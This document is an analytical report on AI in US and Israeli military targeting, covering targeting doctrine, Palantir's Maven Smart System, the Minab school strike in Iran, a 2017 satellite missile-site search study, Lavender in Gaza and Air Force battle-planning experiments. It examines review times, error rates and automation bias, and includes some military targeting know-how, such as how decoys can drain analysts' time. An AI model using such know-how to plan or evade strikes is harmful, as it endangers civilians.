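A program that searches satellite images might flag a long vehicle beside a warehouse, drawing a box around it and labeling it a possible missile launcher. An analyst then checks the image to judge whether the label is plausible, which should remove the crudest false alarms, such as a row of shipping containers. The analyst can drop the vehicle or keep watching it.

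To identify the vehicle, the staff point other sensors at it. Software can put the radar, video and radio intercepts side by side, and a person decides whether they amount to a positive identification, meaning one that rests on observed characteristics. This should keep the staff from mistaking a fuel tanker for a launcher because the two look alike from above. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) explains that targeting needs finer distinctions than ordinary intelligence work. (She used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, or NGA, which interprets satellite images.) For many purposes it is enough to know that an object is a tank, but someone choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. A program can learn the difference only from labelled images of both, and those go out of date when an enemy modifies or disguises its tanks.

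In the next step, target development, analysts establish what the object does. They open an electronic target folder and collect evidence of how the enemy uses the vehicle and the warehouse, and what it would lose without them. The Pentagon's 2016 manual had guidelines for citing sources in the folder. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* illustrates their purpose with a building that might be a weapons cache or a general store full of civilians. Language models can search and summarise documents for the folder, but analysts have to judge whether the documents are correct and recent. An image program is of limited help because a weapons store and a food store can look the same from above. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights the manual's warning that carelessness at this stage could in extreme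 cases have "negative strategic repercussions".

When the folder meets the command's standards, the object goes on a "candidate target list". (A candidate in this sense is much further along than an AI's unconfirmed candidate, because people have already researched it.)

In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the command, such as the CIA or the NGA, check whether the staff have understood the target's function. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or that may also have civilian uses, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. The agencies cannot stop a strike and only inform the commander about the risk. Rationing scarce analysts makes sense, but this method is somewhat circular, since a commander has to suspect that the staff have misread a target before asking outsiders to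 check. Software that looked for contradictions in every target's folder could help with this problem.

A board or similar body then validates the target. Its members check that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. This check should catch targets that the staff have identified correctly but that forces should not attack. Software can retrieve the relevant rules, and military lawyers advise on how to interpret them. A valid target may still carry restrictions, such as a ban on using cluster munitions against it.

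A separate no-strike list covers protected places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. A computer can check a target's coordinates against the list almost instantly, but it will miss a school that nobody has added to the list. People have to keep the list current, and the Joint Chiefs expect them to do so continuously.

The staff also match weapons to the target and estimate collateral damage, the harm to nearby civilians and their property. Computer models predict a weapon's effects from details such as the target's size and hardness and the weapon's angle of arrival, and trained, certified staff estimate the risk to civilians. This should catch strikes on real military targets that would kill too many people nearby. Commanders may not decide on the estimate alone, and the cases of greatest concern go to the defence secretary or the president. But the estimate is only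 valid if the target has been correctly identified, and if the records list a school as a barracks, the children inside will presumably not be counted.

Finally, the staff rank the validated targets, and the commander approves, changes or rejects the list. Software can propose a ranking and match aircraft to targets. The commander should notice if the list as a whole does not serve the campaign, or if a strike would destroy a useful source of intelligence. Before launch, the staff should check again that each target is where they think it is and still matters.

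A launcher that appears during the day's fighting and may drive off within the hour goes through a faster process called dynamic targeting. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The staff do the validation, the no-strike check and the damage estimate during the "target" step. They may know much less about such a target before they strike it. If one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the Joint Chiefs allow for a "much abbreviated" approval process. AI is probably most useful in dynamic targeting, because the launcher may leave before a slower answer arrives, but people also have the least evidence for checking the AI's answer.

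### What Maven shows an analyst

Project Maven is the best-known American attempt to use AI in this process. Robert Work launched it in 2017 as the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Its first programs found and labelled vehicles and other objects in that video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir soon took its place.

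Maven now covers several AI projects, including Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the system from public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished company documents. The user sees a map that combines drone video, radar, satellite images, signals and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. When a vision program finds a possible target in a video feed, a yellow box appears around it. The user can select it, compare the aircraft that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike without leaving the system.

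Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who ran Maven in its early years, recalled that his teams had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, the system could save a lot of time without reducing the time people spend analysing a target.

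An analyst who had to examine every yellow box would soon fall behind. Vision programs usually attach a confidence score to each detection, and operators can hide everything below a chosen score. But a score of 90% is reliable only if about nine in ten such detections are right in the current terrain and weather, which someone has to test. Pierson finds little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty, and says organisations therefore resort to manual review. Simpler filters, by area, date or type of object, remove items that nobody needs at the moment, whether or not the labels are right.

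A second sensor can remove false alarms. In the earlier example, a program flagged 50 candidates, of which 16 were tanks. If radar then supports 15 of the tanks and only nine of the 34 false alarms, 24 candidates remain and precision rises from 32% to about 63%, but the system misses one more tank. The gain depends on the two sensors making different mistakes, and a metal decoy shaped like a tank might fool both.

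Human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels, according to CSIS. Accepting a label does not give an analyst authority to strike. Under the 2018 doctrine, that authority comes from the commander, who can delegate both the validation of targets and the approval of the list. Because one program covers everything from the yellow box to the strike order, people can easily treat accepting a label and authorizing a strike as one decision, and the command has to keep the two separate.

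### What the performance figures measure

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven are old. It correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy was below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Air Force Times takes these numbers from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has improved "dramatically" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer error rate.

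Performance in bad weather may matter more than average performance, because an enemy can choose to move when visibility is poor. Camouflage also lowers performance. Matviyuk, whom Air Force Times interviewed about drones in Ukraine, said automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets there because they are camouflaged.

Another well-known figure comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System could match the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war that began in 2003, which had more than 2,000 staff. Even if the comparison is somewhat generous, a hundredfold reduction is very large. But it compares an exercise with a war, and it measures how much work a team gets through, which could rise even as the share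 of wrong targets rose. An exercise is a good place to count wrong targets because the organisers know what they put where, but the passage CSIS quotes doesn't include such a count.

An unnamed NGA official told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the claim without describing any test behind it.

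### Maven at war

By May 2025 the Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates that it later had roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that the system would become a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for fiscal year 2027 for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

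The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said they had relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Staff could prepare fixed targets long in advance, so nobody had to review a target in 86 seconds, the average interval between strikes at 1,000 a day.

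The language model inside the system was Anthropic's Claude, which the US military also reportedly used, through a Palantir system, in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Accounts differ on what Claude did in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more modest role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents. His sources, who include former military officials, think fixed sites in Iran came from a target list the military had compiled over decades. Both accounts could be partly right if Claude picked or ranked entries from a list that people had made.

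The Pentagon says a person is always in the loop, and Albergotti describes how this normally works for fixed targets. Military lawyers scrutinise the target list, and reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Some other counts are higher. Iran has no Tomahawks, but the Trump administration at first tried to blame it for the strike.

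Much of what the public knows about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from one Bloomberg investigation, which drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. Many other outlets have repeated Bloomberg's reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The clearest failure was outdated data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017, and that commercial satellite images from 2018 show bright paint and a football field. A US analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the database that staff used to prepare targets. Officials reviewed the building again in later years but did not correct the entry, according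 to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

The New York Times had separately reported that the inquiry would probably blame outdated targeting information, as Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* noted. The evidence for outdated data is therefore stronger than the evidence for the other failures. The Times also reported that staff had used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school, which is odd because the commercial images from 2018 did show it.

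The officials' accounts do not describe an AI error in the narrow sense, such as a vision program labelling a school as a barracks or a language model inventing a source. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself.

It is less clear why the review failed. Some Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to notice old or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg. This resembles automation bias, except that Maven may not have been checking for those problems. Maven also did in minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which map where civilians are and look for less dangerous ways to attack, never reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut their staff, although Defense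 Secretary Lloyd Austin had approved a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian casualties. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* traces that plan to work under the first Trump administration.

Several steps in the doctrine would have helped little once the database was wrong. The no-strike list covers only places that somebody has recognised as protected, and a damage estimate would probably have been based on wrong information about who was in the building. Outside vetting might have caught the mistake, but a commander who saw an ordinary Guard facility in the records had little reason to ask for it.

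#### Who was at fault?

Albergotti's sources, speaking in March, blamed analysts for overlooking changes in the images and a school that appeared in Iranian business listings, or for failing to add the school to the database. He argues that AI probably would not have made this error, because it can search far more material. He may well be right about the technology, since Pierson lists detecting changes between images among the mature uses of computer vision. But software finds changes only if somebody runs it on the right images, and Albergotti could not establish whether anyone had asked for a comparison at Minab. Blaming people instead of AI is also too simple, because the later reports suggest that what staff believed about the software affected how carefully they checked.

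Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data. That may settle the legal question, but it doesn't show whether anyone had told the staff which records the system checked and which it passed on without checking.

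The Pentagon has given no full account of its own. It opened an inquiry in March, and in July The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the intelligence part had been delayed. In October an official said the investigation was still under way. Other officials said it had been all but complete for months, and unnamed sources said advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth wanted to hold the report until after the November elections. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful". By then both the House and the Senate had added language to their draft defence bills to force the report's release.

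A UN-backed fact-finding mission judged the strike more harshly, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

Crootof (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, calls Minab a preventable tragedy "with an AI twist" and compares it with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians after a misidentification. US forces can make such mistakes without the current version of Maven, so removing the software would not solve the problem.

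Speed could still make the problem worse. If staff get one target in 1,000 badly wrong, a campaign of 100 strikes a day will produce such an error about every ten days, while a campaign of 1,000 strikes a day will produce about one a day. A military that strikes ten times as many targets has to cut its error rate to a tenth to avoid making more errors. Jack Shanahan, another early head of Project Maven, told Albergotti that there is a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review".

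After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. They could partly make up for vetting being optional, because they do not depend on a commander suspecting a problem. But they can use only the records they can access, and the 2019 note about Minab was in a separate system. Each anomaly they flag also gives people more to check before a strike.

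## How long do analysts take to check what an AI has found?

The tools that Palantir added to Maven after Minab help only if somebody has time to check what they flag. Published claims about military AI seldom separate the time people spend checking from the time the computer takes. Researchers recorded both in a 2017 academic experiment, and also counted misses and false alarms. Their software is old, but the experiment is still a good place to start.

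Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, describe a search for air-defence missile sites along the coast of south-eastern China. The University of Missouri team used commercial satellite images in which each pixel covers about a metre. A site typically has four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a command post. Roads often connect the pads, and earth banks often surround them.

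### The Missouri search

The researchers first had to train a program to recognise the pattern. They had only 94 images of Chinese missile sites outside the search area, which is very few for training a neural network, so they began with ResNet-101, a network that had already learned general visual features from 1.2 million ordinary photographs. They also made 9,504 versions of each satellite image by rotating, mirroring and shifting it and removing the colour, which gave them 893,376 examples. To teach the network what a missile site does not look like, they added images of the land five kilometres to the north, south, east and west of each site. The network's average accuracy on images held back from training was 98.2%.

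The researchers then ran the network on satellite images of about 88,640 square kilometres of land, an area slightly smaller than Portugal. They cut the images into about 19.7 million squares, or "chips", each 256 metres wide. Neighbouring chips overlapped by three quarters, so that a site at the edge of one would be near the middle of another. The network gave each chip a confidence score, and the researchers kept only the 9,278 chips that scored at least 99%.

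A single site usually triggers detections in several neighbouring chips. A clustering program merged these detections into single locations and ranked the locations by combined signal strength, strongest first. This left 2,079 candidates covering about 136 square kilometres, or 0.15% of the land.

The clustering program also discarded every detection that had no neighbours, because an isolated detection is usually an error. This removed a real missile site that the network had flagged with 99.999% confidence, so none of the reviewers saw it.

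Four people with no experience of satellite images then checked the candidates. Three were students and the fourth was a recent graduate working in the university's IT department. They had a one-hour briefing, about 15 sample pictures and up to 15 minutes to practise. A web page showed them each candidate in close-up next to a wider view of the area. They pressed A to accept it or R to reject it, and the next candidate appeared automatically. They could also go back to correct mistakes, since people who press the same key hundreds of times sometimes press it by accident.

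The four novices took an average of 42.3 minutes to go through all 2,079 candidates, or about 1.2 seconds per candidate. Two people with at least 1,000 hours of experience averaged 43 minutes, so experience made little difference to speed. Their individual times varied widely, though. Davis, who had prepared the briefing, finished in 26.5 minutes, while a student who had recently left the military took 59.4.

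For comparison, three other students, who had an average of about 700 hours' experience with such images, searched the region without the program. They took between 41.5 and 76.8 hours. The researchers subtracted the time spent on land that the program had skipped, which brought the average to 57.2 hours. The novices with the program were therefore 81 times faster.

#### Were they as accurate?

The researchers compared accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

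F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A reviewer who finds 15 of the 16 sites and wrongly accepts one other place scores 30 ÷ 32, or about 94%. The formula leaves out the places a reviewer correctly rejects, so large areas of empty land do not inflate the score. Novices using the program averaged 89.9%, and students searching by eye averaged 90.0%. The two experienced reviewers using the program each scored 96.8%, the highest score possible after the clustering program had discarded one of the sites.

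The near-identical averages are weaker evidence than they look, because there were only 16 sites and each one changes recall by about six percentage points. The novices' individual scores ranged from 79% to 94%. Each novice saw 15 real sites, and together they wrongly rejected five out of 60, with one reviewer making four of those five mistakes. They were far better at rejecting false alarms, and accepted only three out of more than 8,000.

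F1 also weights misses and false alarms equally, although a miss could be worse for a pilot who flies over the site. Nobody had an independent list of every site in the region. The total of 16 comes from an open-source compilation, which listed 14, and two more that the searchers found. If the compilation and all nine searchers missed a site, it would not count against any of them, although the researchers were extremely confident that there were no others.

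### How long the computer took

The novices spent an average of 42 minutes looking at candidates and pressing keys. SpaceNews mistakenly reported this as the computer's average time to search the area. The mistake is understandable, because what appears to be the university's press release, republished as ShareCG's *Deep Learning Used for Rapid Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, also gives 42 minutes as the search time of "the deep learning approach".

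The computer took much longer. Scanning the region took about 13 hours on four graphics processors. Before that, a server had to cut up the images and load them into a database, which took about eight hours for a full-sized map cell, and there were ten cells. Preparing the training images and training the network took another 23 hours, though the team could reuse the trained network elsewhere.

The novices and the software together had an F1 score of 90%, but SpaceNews also reported that figure as the software's accuracy and said it matched that of human analysts. Only 15 of the software's 2,079 candidates were real sites, so more than 99% of its list was wrong before people checked it.

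The wait for an answer would have shrunk by much less than a factor of 81. The scan and the review together took about 14 hours, which is four times faster than one person searching by eye. Preparation adds eight hours if all ten cells ran at once, bringing the total to about 22 hours and reducing the speedup to 2.6 times. If the server prepared the cells one after another, the whole process would have taken longer than the visual search. Three people could also have divided the region and searched it by eye in about 19 hours.

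The saving was mostly in human work, and it is still very large if analysts are scarce. The computer's share of the time has presumably shrunk since 2017, because graphics processors are now much faster, while people still need about as long to look at a picture.

### Why most detections of rare objects are false

A network with 98% accuracy can produce a list that is 99% wrong because missile sites are so rare. Nearly all of the 19.7 million chips show fields, hills and towns, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than there are sites to find.

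The same laboratory gave a more extreme example in a follow-up study, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020). According to the study, a detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors when scanning 10,000 square kilometres, if each pixel covers half a metre, each chip is 128 pixels wide, and neighbouring chips overlap by half.

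Simple division gives a higher number than the published figure. A chip is 64 metres wide, and with a 50% overlap a new one starts every 32 metres in each direction, so there is one chip for every 1,024 square metres. An area of 10,000 square kilometres therefore contains about 9.77 million chips, and 1% of those is about 97,700 errors. The published figure would be right for 9,000 square kilometres. That is about the average area of the ten cells in the Missouri search, so the researchers may have used 9,000 in the calculation and written 10,000 in the text.

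If the 10,000 square kilometres contained two real objects, each appearing in four overlapping chips, the detector would find them about eight times, among 97,700 false alarms. A person would need about 33 hours to look through these detections at 1.2 seconds each. The Missouri students needed about six and a half hours to search an area of that size by eye, so a detector with 99% accuracy would have made the work take about five times as long.

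The Missouri network did much better than this, and much better than its own test results implied. At the 99% confidence threshold, it wrongly flagged 1.6% of the empty test images. At that rate, it would have raised about 315,000 false alarms across 19.7 million chips, but it flagged only 9,278 chips in total. The test rate was not a good estimate because the team had just 376 original images of empty land, and 1.6% of those is only six mistakes. Much of the region may also have been easier to classify than the land near known missile sites. Anyone planning a search would have to run the detector over part of the actual terrain to find out how many false alarms to expect.

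### Shortening the list

For the 2020 study, Cannaday and colleagues scanned the same region with a newer network. It produced 354 candidates, including all 16 real sites.

(The two papers disagree about the older network. Marcum and colleagues give 9,278 raw detections before clustering, while Cannaday and colleagues give 93,000 for what seems to be the same scan. The 2017 paper lists the detections for each map cell and they add up to 9,278, so a misplaced decimal point in the later paper is the likeliest explanation. Both papers put the number of candidates after clustering at about 2,100.)

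The researchers then searched the area around each of the 354 candidates for the parts of a missile site. They trained separate detectors for launch pads, missiles, launcher vehicles and groups of those vehicles. A round water-treatment plant might look like a missile site overall, but it should not have any launchers. The researchers used a small neural network to decide whether to keep each candidate, based on the number of parts found near it. This reduced the list to 55 without losing a real site, and false alarms fell by 88%, from 338 to 39.

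Other ways of combining the detectors shortened the list further but dropped real sites. The table shows how long a person would need to review each list at the novices' speed and at a slower five minutes per candidate. All the times except the 42 minutes are estimates, because the 2020 study did not include a timed review.

| Method | Candidates | Real sites missed | Review at 1.2 seconds each | Review at 5 minutes each |
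|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network and clustering | 2,079 | 1 | 42 minutes | 173 hours |
| 2020 network alone | 354 | 0 | 7 minutes | 30 hours |
| 2020 network and parts, longest list | 55 | 0 | 1 minute | 4.6 hours |
| 2020 network and parts, shorter list | 26 | 1 | 32 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| 2020 network and parts, shortest list | 21 | 3 | 26 seconds | 1.8 hours |

The 2020 results probably overstate performance somewhat. The team tried more than 200 combinations on the same 16 sites and highlighted the best ones, some of which may have done well partly by luck. A new region could easily contain a site that the 55-candidate method would miss.

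The order of the list also matters, because an analyst who has to stop early will have seen more of the real sites if they are near the top. In the list of 354, the average position of a real site was about 63rd. Using the parts to re-rank the list moved the average up to about 16th. The best possible average was 8.5, with all 16 real sites at the top.

### A formula for the total time

The time from starting a search to having a checked list has three parts:

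Total time = machine time + (candidates × seconds per candidate) + (doubtful cases × time per doubtful case)

If several analysts share the work, the last two parts shrink roughly in proportion to their number.

In the Missouri search, the scan took 13 hours and the quick review took 42 minutes. The reviewers spent no extra time on doubtful cases because they had to accept or reject every candidate on the spot. Working analysts would want to set some aside. If they set aside 20 of the 2,079 candidates and spent ten minutes on each, comparing older images and data from other sensors, that would add three hours and 20 minutes, nearly five times the length of the quick review.

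The time it takes to check each candidate affects where to set the threshold. If each check takes about a second, cutting the list from 55 candidates to 26 saves about half a minute, which is far too little to justify missing a missile site. If each check takes five minutes, the shorter list saves almost two and a half hours, and a commander who needs the answer the same afternoon might accept the risk.

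When a quick look at each detection is enough, it makes sense to set the threshold low and show people more detections. The 2017 team could have shown its reviewers all 9,278 raw detections, including the one that the clustering program wrongly discarded. Reviewing them at 1.2 seconds each would have taken a little over three hours.

The formula also helps to assess a more general objection. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that the extra time people need to check an AI's output can cancel out the time it saves. The argument concerns warnings of nuclear attack, where a rare mistake could be catastrophic. The objection does not hold for the Missouri search, in which each check took about a second. It is much more plausible when the software is only slightly faster than the method it replaces, or when every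 output needs a long investigation.

### What made the Missouri task easy

The novices worked so quickly because the sites stay in one place and have a recognisable shape. The researchers excluded sites more than about 250 metres across from their data because they would not fit in the network's window. Mobile launchers are harder to find. Davis told SpaceNews that they can hide in a cave and come out to fire, and the search for them needs a separate discussion.

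The reviewers also had a fairly simple question to answer. Marcum and colleagues counted a place as a missile site whether or not it was in use, because one satellite image often cannot show the difference. Crews routinely move the missiles between sites or store them in nearby buildings. A reviewer who pressed A was therefore saying only that the place looked like a missile site. Finding out whether it could shoot down an aircraft that day would usually take more images and more time.

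As far as is known, nobody was trying to fool this network. An enemy who expected such a search could build cheap rings of dummy launch pads. An analyst could reject 500 crude dummies at a glance in ten minutes, but would need 83 hours if each were good enough to require a ten-minute check. Good decoys can therefore protect real sites by using up analysts' time, even if the analysts eventually recognise every one.

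Finally, this was an experiment in which a wrong key press lowered a score, and nobody was going to attack the places that the students accepted. In a war, an accepted candidate would still have to go through target development, validation and a damage estimate, which would take far longer than 1.2 seconds.

### What military figures add

An Army test suggests the gain is much smaller under conditions closer to military use. In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting at the 18th Airborne Corps, described a recent test in which algorithms narrowed down the data and analysts then checked the results. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the work took about an hour, down from more than 320 minutes. That is about five times faster, compared with 81 times faster for the Missouri novices.

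O'Callaghan also said that the AI alone had a precision of 44% and people alone about 85%, while people who used the AI to know where to look exceeded 95%. If so, the combination did better than either alone, which the Missouri novices did not achieve. But these are an Army officer's figures for an Army project, and it is unclear how many targets were missed or whether he meant precision in the technical sense.

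He mentioned an area of 700 square kilometres. If the test covered that area, the analysts checked about 12 square kilometres a minute, compared with roughly 2,100 for the Missouri novices. The Army's targets may have been smaller or harder to identify, or its hour may have included steps that the Missouri team timed separately. A checking speed measured on one task is a bad basis for predicting the speed on another.

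More recent official figures mostly measure output. Officials told Katrina Manson that computer vision and language models had raised output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000, according to Hvylya, which relays a WIRED excerpt from her book. According to the same account, the time that one cell needs between first spotting a target and hitting it has fallen from hours to minutes.

A daily total does not show how long anyone spent checking each target. One person handling 5,000 targets a day, working around the clock, would have about 17 seconds for each. Giving each target ten minutes of one person's attention would take about 833 hours of work a day, or 104 people on eight-hour shifts. A large command could probably find 104 people, so the same total could reflect careful checking or almost none. An outsider would need to know how many reviewers there were and how much of their day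 they spent checking to tell which it was.

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, written about the operations in Iran, warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may end up driving human decisions. This could happen if the software adds candidates faster than analysts can clear them. A commander can deal with the resulting backlog by finding more analysts, raising the threshold for flagging candidates or allowing less time for each check. The last of these is the easiest to do without announcing it.

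### The 20-second checks in Gaza

The best-known claim about checking time concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants whom the military could kill. One source, quoted in Longreads (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the target was male.

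The sources were anonymous. The 20-second figure is one person's estimate of what was normal early in the war, and nobody has published a measurement.

The Israeli military, the IDF, rejects this description. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. Its directives require analysts to independently examine each target and check that it meets the definitions in international law.

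The military's reply and the report disagree about what Lavender was. Their accounts of the checks conflict less than they seem to, because the military described what its rules require and the source described what people did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts at least partly compatible, and treats what happened after the machine's initial analysis as the main issue. The military did not give its own figure for how long the checks took.

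Twenty seconds is about 16 times as long as the Missouri novices spent on a candidate, but the comparison is misleading. A reviewer can see a missile site in the picture, but can't see in the same way whether a man belongs to an armed group. If the source is right, the reviewers were instead checking the person's sex, which would catch an error only when Lavender had marked a woman. They could have spent a minute on that without learning much more.

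Amoroso and colleagues cite a reported error rate of about 10%. UPI (2024) puts the reported number of people identified at 37,000. If both figures were right and the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake, and nearly all the men among them would have passed the check. Checking the list at 20 seconds a name would take one person about 206 hours. At half an hour a name, it would take 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. Twenty analysts could do it in less than six months, so a slower check was possible, but not at the pace of the military's strikes at the time.

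Pressure from superiors may also have shortened the checks. Amoroso and colleagues quote an anonymous source who compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. They conclude that the practice broke the legal duty to take precautions in attack. That conclusion follows fairly easily if the reporting is accurate, but the military disputes the underlying facts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. If those systems logged when an analyst opened each file and when the approval came, the records could show how long the checks took.

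## Do AI-generated attack plans save time once people have checked them?

After a commander approves a target, someone has to plan the attack, which means choosing an aircraft and a weapon, and often a tanker, a jammer and a second aircraft to watch the target. The military calls such a proposed plan a course of action. Since 2025, the US Air Force has run experiments to test software that helps write these plans, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

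A round lasts about two weeks and takes place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Software companies and a team of military programmers each write a program for one small part of the work. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try the programs in simulated battles and tell the programmers what is wrong.

To measure the effect, the Air Force has battle managers handle one simulated battle without AI and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), by an Air Force public affairs writer, describes this method. Changing the battle stops people from repeating their earlier answers, but they have also had practice by the time they get the software, which may account for some of the improvement. Having a few crews fight the second battle without AI would show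 how much of the improvement comes from practice.

### The three rounds of 2025

Four companies and a military team took part in DASH 1, with American and Canadian battle managers. Their programs proposed which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in a given situation, such as attacking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one. (The Air Force's photographs date the round to April 2025. Aerospace America puts it in June, which is when the Air Force announced the results.)

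With the software, the average decision took a seventh of the time, and the programs generated three times as many valid solutions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* notes that these figures came from an initial analysis. The colonel in charge said that machine errors were "on par with human error", but the Air Force did not say how often the people were wrong, so it is hard to judge how accurate the machines were.

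DASH 2 followed in July, with six companies and a military team. Their programs had to pick the best available weapon system for a target. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the software was 400 times faster per plan.

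The wait for an answer shrank by a smaller factor, 120, from 16 minutes to eight seconds. Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the project, gave a much lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, saying the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. He may have been averaging over several programs or measuring a different step. Neither officer said that his figure included the time people spent checking the plans.

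Some of the ten plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared weapon in cloudy weather. Cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor, so the weapon might not find it. A battle manager could easily overlook this, because the aircraft, the weapon and the target may all be real and the plan may look sensible unless it is checked against the forecast.

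Other officials sounded much more enthusiastic. In the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, Colonel Jonathan Zall said DASH 2 had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical", and Ohlund looked forward to commanders pursuing several attacks at once. Claude told reporters a few days later that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to check that the plans were viable. But he expected later versions to make fewer errors, and pointed out that a two-week sprint leaves no time to build in checks and balances. The announcement also said that fixing one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That is encouraging, but it is an estimate of how corrected software would have performed.

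DASH 3 produced the most impressive result. Its programs had to write fuller plans, for problems such as striking a target, moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged, or protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best program's plans were "viable and tactically valid", while people took around 19 minutes and only 48% of their plans met the standard. The programs needed less than a minute. (This round seems to have begun in September 2025, when the Air Force photographed Ohlund briefing the participants, although SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* dates it to December.)

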